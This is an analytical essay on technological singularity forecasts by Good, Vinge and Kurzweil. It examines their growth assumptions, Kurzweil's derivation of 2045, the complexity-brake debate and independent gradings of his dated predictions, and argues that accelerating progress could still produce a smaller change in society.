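# Singularity forecasts and the case for a smaller change in society

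## What singularity forecasts claim, and what a smaller change would mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change so fast that it transforms human life. Mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors have been predicting something like it since the middle of the twentieth century, usually for a date a few decades ahead. Much of the argument since then has been about whether and when machines could reach that level of intelligence. But a critic can also accept that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and still expect life over the following decades to change only about as much as it did after electrification, or less. Judging that view requires knowing what the forecasters predicted, and in what units.

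### The forecasts

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes on almost every value, so the metaphor suits a loss of predictability better than growth to infinity. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, without giving a date or mechanism or mentioning thinking machines.

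The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people could then hand over all the problems of science and technology and stop working. Good (1965) tightened the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not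 that this would happen within the twentieth century, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He argues for the explosion but, in that passage at least, gives no separate argument that society would be transformed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his date largely on the hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals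 adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that superhuman minds would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his forecast, people will live as long as they want, which he notes is not quite the same as living forever, and no distinction will remain between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he does not date the Singularity to the early 2030s because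 the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but the multiplier varies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the figure is a millionfold in the publisher's summary of the sequel. This thousandfold difference apparently doesn't change the story, which suggests that the claim about human life doesn't depend on the number.

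### Three ideas under one name

These men's predictions differed. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The intelligence-explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so improvements keep multiplying until they reach physical limits. Vinge's event-horizon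 school, named after the boundary of a black hole, holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything after such minds appear, because predicting a superhuman mind's choices would take a mind at least as good.

As Yudkowsky points out, the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon by predicting at all, and the intelligence explosion by assuming that superhuman researchers would not change the pace. People still mix the schools. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the Singularity was under way and described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is the first school's view. Kurzweil, too, is inconsistent. In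 an interview, BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he explains the Singularity as something so far beyond our understanding that we cannot imagine what will happen, although his books describe at length what will happen.

Unlike the other singularity forecasts, the event horizon doesn't imply a large change, because a change can be unpredictable without being large. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can foresee losing, and the board stays the same. Hal Finney made a similar point in a debate on a mailing list for technological optimists (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998): a butterfly understands nothing of human society but predicts humans well enough to avoid them. In the same debate, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and progress after that will be qualitatively harder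 to understand. He left open what the world would look like afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been trying to get a specific claim about speed from him, complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

### Shapes of growth

The other two schools do make claims about speed, which depend on the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Logistic growth (the S-curve) looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

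In the table below, the exponential quantity doubles every ten years. The double-exponential doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The hyperbolic follows 50/(50 − t), where t is the year, so its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, from 2% a year at size 1 to 4% a year at size 2. The logistic starts out much like the exponential but has a ceiling of 10.

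| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | infinite | 7.8 |

Early data alone rarely show which curve the world is on. After thirty years, the curve headed for infinity is the lowest of the four. After ten years, the exponential is at 2 and the logistic is at 1.8, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide, even though only the logistic will level off.

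Kurzweil claims exponential growth for technology in general and double-exponential growth for information technology. He illustrates the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which goes to infinity, but he says the growth rates he predicts stay finite. He uses "Singularity" to mean the part of the curve that looks vertical to an unenhanced human. The date is partly a matter of judgement because an exponential curve has no special point. Rescaling the axis moves the "knee", where growth seems to take off.

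The distinction between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate causes more trouble than the shapes do. Suppose world output grows at 3% a year, and AI adds 20% to it over a decade, after which growth returns to 3%. The world is permanently richer by about six years of ordinary growth. Suppose instead that AI raises the growth rate from 3% to 4% and keeps it there. The difference is hardly noticeable in the first year, but after fifty years output is 62% above the old path and the gap is still widening. Economists define explosive growth as about 30% a year or more. At 30%, output grows almost fourteenfold in ten years, which would take 89 years at 3%. A headline about AI "adding trillions to the economy" could describe any of these cases.

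### Measuring the size of a change

Kurzweil prefers to measure progress in years at the rate of the year 2000. He estimates that progress in the twentieth century amounted to about 20 such years, and that progress in the twenty-first will amount to about 20,000. These comparisons are dramatic, but they depend on a judgment about what counts as progress, and no statistical office measures it in this unit.

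Output is easier to count, and in the 1998 debate Hanson proposed growth in world product as the test. He cited two facts against the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years to about 1900, while the human brain ran at the same speed. Over the next century, computing speeds soared but growth changed little. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. He added that output might be the wrong measure, since laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate of absorption has long been a limit.

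He also estimated that output might double every two years if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace. He was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, but it amounts to growth of 41% a year, which is well above the threshold for explosive growth. A change smaller than Vinge expected could therefore still be very large.

Most people would ask first about how they live and die, including how long they live, how many years they do paid work, and what sort of household they live in. These things can change a great deal with little change in output. A cheap pill against ageing, for example, would add little to measured output but alter nearly everything else. Output could also multiply without changing daily life, if the growth came from machines selling computation to one another. Kurzweil and Good made their boldest promises about people's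 lives (no involuntary death, no need to work), so a forecast that comes true only in computing has failed in the part that made it a forecast about civilisation.

### Later, slower, lower, narrower

Sceptics tend to conflate four different claims about the transformation, which are that it will come later, happen more slowly, end in a smaller change, or affect fewer parts of life than forecast. If the transformation is pictured as an S-curve, the first three claims correspond to moving the curve to the right, flattening its slope and lowering its ceiling. The fourth limits the parts of life to which the curve applies.

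Moving the forecast to a later date delays the predicted change without making it smaller. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and its absence shows that he was wrong about the timing. Someone who expects the Singularity in 2145 still expects an equally large change. The other three moves make the change itself smaller, each in a different way.

If machines improve themselves more slowly, over two centuries, people may still end up with everything Kurzweil describes, but no generation would live through a rupture and institutions would have time to adjust. Hanson's doubts about Vinge were mostly about the speed of change.

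Vinge himself gave one of the best descriptions of how progress could stop short of a Singularity. He considered that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the hardware of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and that people might fail to automate the design work that keeps chips improving. In that case, hardware would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up", and the result would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. In the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely future. His second choice, ahead of every gentler version, was a future with no Singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

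The narrower change also appears briefly in Vinge's essay, where he writes that without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, expected a similarly narrow change even in a world with posthumans. He argued that firms and markets already do things no single mind can grasp; he had heard, for example, that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. He therefore thought that linking brains directly would revolutionise life for individuals, but that "above the human level not much would change".

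Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next. For example, a missed date is weak evidence about the ceiling, as is slow adoption by hospitals about what AI can discover. When a deadline passes, an observer usually cannot tell whether the predicted growth is delayed or slower than forecast, so disappointed forecasters tend to think it is delayed, while their critics tend to think it is slower.

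### The forecast as a chain

Between a faster chip and a longer life lie a number of separate steps, and each needs its own argument.

1. Computing trends lead to machine intelligence at the human level.
2. Intelligent machines improve their own successors, and the gains compound.
3. Greater intelligence speeds up discovery in science, medicine and engineering.
4. Discoveries raise economic output.
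5. People, firms and institutions adopt what has become possible.
6. Adoption changes how people live and die.

The first step is uncertain because more computing power does not necessarily mean more intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) treats intelligence as efficiency, the power to steer the world towards one's goals divided by the resources used. On that definition, a machine that needs ten times the hardware for the same result is less intelligent, so a chart of growing computing power does not by itself show growing intelligence. The second step depends on how the first AI is built. Muehlhauser cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who expects an intelligence explosion if people build the first AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reaching human level does not show that the method is extendible.

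A chain like this can lead to less change than forecast in two ways. First, a step can fail. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. Second, every step can hold but pass on only part of the gain, which is the possibility that matters most for a smaller change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine intelligence rises a billionfold and each of the five later steps passes on the square root of the gain from the step before. The gain falls from a billion to about 32,000, then 178, then 13, then 3.7, and people's lives change by a factor of 1.9.

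The forecasters would reasonably object to the second step in that calculation, because they expect self-improvement to increase the gain. If self-improvement squares the billion and the remaining four steps still take square roots, the final factor is 13. They would add that the chain is a loop, because higher output pays for more computers and research, which feed the first step again. We need evidence on how much of the gain each step passes on and how strongly the last step feeds back into the first.

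## How Kurzweil derives 2045 and 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil links faster chips to a changed civilisation through a general claim about evolution, the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that in both, the products of one stage become the tools of the next. DNA gave living things a record of what had worked, so later evolution went faster, and engineers now use computers to design computers. He concludes that the rate of progress grows exponentially, and so do the "returns", his word for the speed, cheapness and power of what the process produces. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

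### A cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each method follows an S-curve, and when the curve levels off, researchers turn to a different method, which starts a new curve. Kurzweil (2020), published in *celebrating*, a reissue of older essays, uses the vacuum tube as an example. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking tubes to make computing cheaper, until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain a vacuum. Transistors, which were already sold in portable radios, then replaced them. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

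Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year when he wrote.

But a series of S-curves need not add up to an exponential. If each new method ends up ten times better than the last and a new one arrives every ten years, the total grows exponentially. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, the doubling time keeps getting longer, and if no more arrive, the whole series is one large S-curve. Five methods in a century is a good record for computing, but it is weak evidence for a law about technology in general. Kurzweil's other examples include DNA sequencing, computer memory, communication speeds and the number of machines on the internet. Nearly all of these involve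 handling information, and none covers housing, surgery or transport.

He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially and speeds up the gathering of knowledge in proportion, the result is double-exponential. (The formula he prints for this case has the square of time in the exponent, which is a weaker curve. His assumptions do give the stronger one.)

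Kurzweil's result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If the computing needed for each new piece of knowledge grew in proportion to the knowledge already gathered, the same equations, with spending held constant, would give linear growth. Kurzweil doesn't test which assumption is closer to the truth, and the productivity of chip research has been falling.

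### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress comes from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate reached at its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil seems to have got the figure this way, because the same method reproduces two of his others. He says that the next 25 years will bring a century of progress, and 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 is exactly 100. For the twentieth century, 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) gives his 20 years. But the method overstates the total because it counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. Adding up the rate continuously gives about 14,760 years. The post *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* gets roughly 20,000 with a smooth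 curve, but only by setting growth at 7.25% a year, or a doubling every nine and a half years.

Shortening the doubling time by about five months therefore adds almost 5,000 years of progress to the century. In general, if the rate of progress doubles every D years, a century contains (D/ln 2) × (2^(100/D) − 1) years of progress at the initial rate. The figures below are calculations, not forecasts.

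| Doubling time of the rate of progress | Years of progress in the century, at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 14,760 |
| 15 years | 2,180 |
| 20 years | 890 |
| 30 years | 390 |
| 50 years | 216 |
| 100 years | 144 |
| Never doubles | 100 |

Lengthening the doubling time for the rate of progress from 10 years to 20 removes 94% of the progress. A critic can therefore accept that progress is accelerating and still expect a far smaller change. The remaining 890 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000, would probably still look like a transformation to anyone who lived through it.

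Kurzweil bases the ten-year figure partly on evidence that inventions spread faster than they used to. The printing press took about a century to come into wide use, while mobile phones and the Web took a few years. These examples show how quickly people adopt an invention, but his calculation depends on how many inventions of that importance arrive per decade.

A ten-year doubling time also has odd implications for the past. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from a technology-policy centre at Princeton, points out that at 7% growth a year, progress between 1992 and 2002 would equal all human progress in the previous million years. Kurzweil can partly answer this because he says the acceleration is itself accelerating, so the doubling time would have been longer in the past and more of the progress would be old. But the problem remains with his own figure of 20 years of progress for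 the twentieth century. If the rate doubled every decade, half of those 20 years fall in the 1990s. The decade of the Web would then have to match the previous nine decades combined, which brought aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and electricity in most homes in rich countries.

The size of the claim also varies with its wording. According to a summary of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), *Kurzweil's Law*, the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000 years. The book instead measures progress in years at the pace of 2000. If the rate has doubled every decade, the progress of the last 10,000 years equals only about 20 years at the 2000 pace, so 10,000 years at that pace would bring about 500 times as much progress.

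A commenter on Econlib (2005) quoted one possible check, based on productivity growth. If annual productivity growth was 3.5% in the decade to 2005 and the rate of progress doubles every decade, it should be 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. American productivity growth stayed in the low single digits throughout. Kurzweil could answer that productivity statistics miss most of what he means by progress, but he would then need another measure that could show the rate failing to double.

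### Where 2045 comes from

The date of the Singularity comes from a separate calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstruct from the book. In outline it goes like this:

1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ computations a second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ computations a second, as much as all human brains.
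3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new hardware will then perform 10³⁵, or a billion times as much as all human brains.
4. Kurzweil counts the mid-2040s as the Singularity, but not the early 2030s.

The fourth step is arbitrary. AI Impacts notes that a factor of a billion might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive. Kurzweil has no theory of how much machine intelligence it takes to transform a society. He picks the year in which $1,000 buys the computing power of the human race, and gets the factor of a billion by dividing a trillion-dollar budget by $1,000. If he had used $100 instead, the same reasoning would have given a factor of ten billion and a later date.

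Steps 2 and 3 rely on a second, unstated assumption, that the doubling time for computing per dollar will keep shrinking, as Kurzweil expects. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. He allows about 14 years for them, so computing per dollar has to double every five or six months, about twice as fast as the yearly doubling he usually cites. He acknowledges that output in the early 2030s could be a thousand times higher than 10¹⁷, but the remaining millionfold rise would still require a doubling about every eight months.

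The next table starts with parity in 2031, holds spending constant, and varies both the threshold and the pace. Like the earlier dates, these are only calculations from the assumptions.

| New hardware each year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.6 months (pace implied by 2045) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2041 | 2046 |
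| A million times | 2040 | 2051 | 2061 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2061 | 2076 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by 14 years at Kurzweil's pace and by 45 years at the slowest pace in the table.

Kurzweil's recent numbers fit the slowest column best, at least as a long-run average. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he says that a dollar spent on a current Nvidia chip buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as a dollar spent on a 1939 computer. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. If the doublings before 1966 took as long as he said in 2001, the average since then is about 16 months. An average can't show the current doubling time, but this one makes it unlikely that the doubling time has been shrinking well below a year.

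In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil expected that by 2020, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ computations a second, his estimate for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, with an advertised speed of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000, a sixth of Kurzweil's figure five years after his date. Nvidia's figure is for very low-precision arithmetic, which is arguably a fair basis for the comparison, since rough calculations may be enough to imitate connections between neurons. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card's speed per $1,000 falls short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of nearly 200.

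A shortfall like this mostly means the predicted event comes later. At a doubling every 18 months, a sixfold shortfall takes about four years to make up. An error in the estimate of the brain's speed would also only shift the date. A longer doubling time matters more because it adds to the delay with every doubling. These figures also don't measure what a billion times more computing would do for people.

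### The countdown graph

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration outside computing is a graph called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, from the origin of life through stone tools, writing and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps between milestones shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

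Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his case, so he plotted fifteen lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the lists, grouped similar entries into 28 clusters, and these also followed the trend.

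The line results partly from how the graph is constructed. The milestone after an event cannot lie in the future, so the gap between the two can never be longer than the time since the first, and no point can lie above the diagonal. Points would lie far below it if the lists contained many closely spaced events from the remote past. The lists contain few such events, perhaps because little happened then, or perhaps because the people who made the lists know and care more about recent things.

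Suppose someone chooses one event for every halving of the time before the present: 8,000 years ago, 4,000 years ago, 2,000 years ago, and so on. The gap after each event is then half the time since that event, and the graph is a perfect straight line whatever history was like. A scholar who chose events this way in 1500 would have found that they seemed to accelerate toward 1500. Combining fifteen lists averages out each compiler's quirks, but it cannot remove the bias they share from all living at the same end of history.

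Even taken at face value, the graph doesn't support the law very well. A straight diagonal line on these axes means that the gap between milestones shrinks in proportion to the time left before some end date, which is hyperbolic growth. If the rate doubled every decade, growth would be exponential and the graph would bend. A hyperbolic series also has to reach its end date. If each gap is half the one before, the gaps after the Web should have been 7 years, then 3.5, and so on, for a total of 14 years. Infinitely many milestones should therefore have passed by about 2005.

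The trend can't continue forever, and two researchers have argued that change will slow down. Modis reads his own milestones as the first half of an S-curve. His fit puts the world near the steepest part now, so change is about as fast as it will ever be and the gaps between milestones should start to lengthen. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fits a hyperbola to the same series, and it reaches infinity around 2029. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, he treats that date as a turning point after which change slows. Kurzweil, who looks at the same milestones, expects human-level AI in 2029 but thinks change will keep accelerating afterwards.

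If Modis or Korotayev is right, the transformation will be slower and smaller than Kurzweil forecast, not just later. But if the milestone lists over-count recent events, their evidence for a peak is as doubtful as his evidence for acceleration. The ceiling of an S-curve is also very uncertain when all the points come from before the bend, because many different ceilings fit those points almost equally well. The milestones are compatible with both a coming slowdown and continued acceleration, so they are weak evidence for either.

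### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 also needs an argument about software, since he says that hardware is not enough. He expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from neuroscience. He said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models. He expected effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, and in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he gives 2029 as the year people will have finished reverse-engineering the brain.

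Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would require a massive acceleration of science, which they expected a "complexity brake" to hinder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation. They also thought a good scan of the brain would not solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would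 not be enough to simulate its flight.

The brake would stop understanding from accelerating, as well as delay the predicted date. If each discovery makes the next one harder, scanners that double in power every year can produce exponentially more data but only steady progress in understanding.

Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the book's arguments. One of his standing arguments is that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. He says the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 23 million after compression, which is less than a word processor, and that random wiring and learning supply the rest of the detail. The genome's size does limit the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but not how hard they are to decipher, since short programs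 can behave in ways that take people a very long time to work out.

Others thought both sides overestimated how well people would need to understand the brain to copy it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand, so a copied brain could work even if nobody knew why.

Machine learning has since made most of this dispute outdated. The leading AI systems of 2026 hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems after training on vast amounts of text, images and code. Their designers took the idea of a neural network loosely from biology, but they did not reverse-engineer the brain, and neuroscientists still have no working model of a whole human brain. Engineers in effect took the third of the three routes and let the training process find the program. One participant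 in a forum discussion of Allen's article, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, recalled Allen's example of something AI could not do, which was to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter guessed that human-level AI would probably not be far off by the time an AI could do that. Language models now make such inferences routinely.

Kurzweil's argument has held up better than Allen's, although his preferred route was wrong. His 2001 essay also briefly describes another route that looks much closer to what happened. He wrote that people could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. He then turned to reverse-engineering, which he called the most compelling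 scenario.

The complexity brake still applies to subjects such as ageing, cancer and the economy. Training a network removes the need to understand intelligence before building it, but it doesn't make these subjects any simpler, and their data often come from slow and expensive experiments rather than existing text. Allen and Greaves applied the complexity brake to the arrival of machine intelligence, where it is now a weak argument. It may be a better argument about what machine intelligence can do once it exists.

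## How the dated predictions have turned out

Some of the forecasters' dated predictions are about computers, and others are about health, schools and markets. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether progress in computing carries over to the rest of life.

### Good and Vinge

The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had predicted. He gave it only a better-than-even chance, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. The miss also doesn't test the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what happens after the first such machine is built.

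Vinge still has time. His thirty years ran out in 2023, but he also gave a fixed window, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the previous thirty years. No system of 2026 clearly stands to people as people stand to animals, which was his comparison, although the best ones beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming. Nor did hardware level off in the early 2000s, the sign he gave of a future without a Singularity. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but computing per dollar kept growing. (Heinz von Foerster's date of November 2026 is a different kind of forecast, since it comes from a curve fitted to world population.)

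Some sceptics think forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates fell around the colleagues' seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly later used anecdotal evidence to propose the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the forecaster's lifetime.

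Good, Vinge and Kurzweil fit the law loosely at best, because their predicted dates fall well past their seventieth birthdays. Good was 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been 86 at the end of 2030, and Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045. Kurzweil will see his date only if he lives unusually long, which he expects to do.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They compared each predicted date with the end of the forecaster's estimated lifespan and found the predictions scattered widely before and after it. But they tested a strong version of the law, in which forecasters expect AI at the very end of their lives, so forecasters may still tend to favour dates they could live to see. They also found a cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which fits Platt's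 complaint better than it fits a fear of death.

AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* corrects another part of that paper, a comparison between groups of forecasters. In the corrected data, which Armstrong considers very sparse, people working on general AI are optimistic, much like futurists, possibly because people who expect AI soon are more likely to make a career of it. Such biases would make the predicted dates less reliable but wouldn't make the predicted change smaller.

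### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made far more predictions that can be checked. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has separate sets for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, according to the science journalist John Rennie's article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

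That October, Kurzweil (2010) published a full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His score fell from 94% to 86% within a year, mostly because the number of partly correct predictions rose from 3 to 17.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine volunteers made 531 ratings, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false, but most of the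 statements there had only one grader.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
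|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and his graders'. Without the "essentially correct" predictions, his October score is still 78%, and Armstrong's volunteers allowed him two extra years, until 2011. Undecided ratings don't explain most of the gap either, since counting them all in his favour would raise the graders' score from 42% to 54%. Most of the remaining 24 points must come from how each side interpreted the wording and divided the text into predictions.

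In a companion post on his method, Armstrong told the volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be something a person could have profited from believing at the time. Kurzweil grades his own predictions more generously. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he rates this essentially correct. He gets close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and he adds that a chip with several cores puts several computers in one device.

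How the text is divided into statements can raise or lower his score. He predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts these as two statements, and one of the volunteers recalled marking the first false and the second true, so a failed forecast earned half marks. Requiring every part of a prediction to be right would be much stricter. If a prediction makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 22%. Many of the 172 statements are also likely to be right or wrong together, so they amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests.

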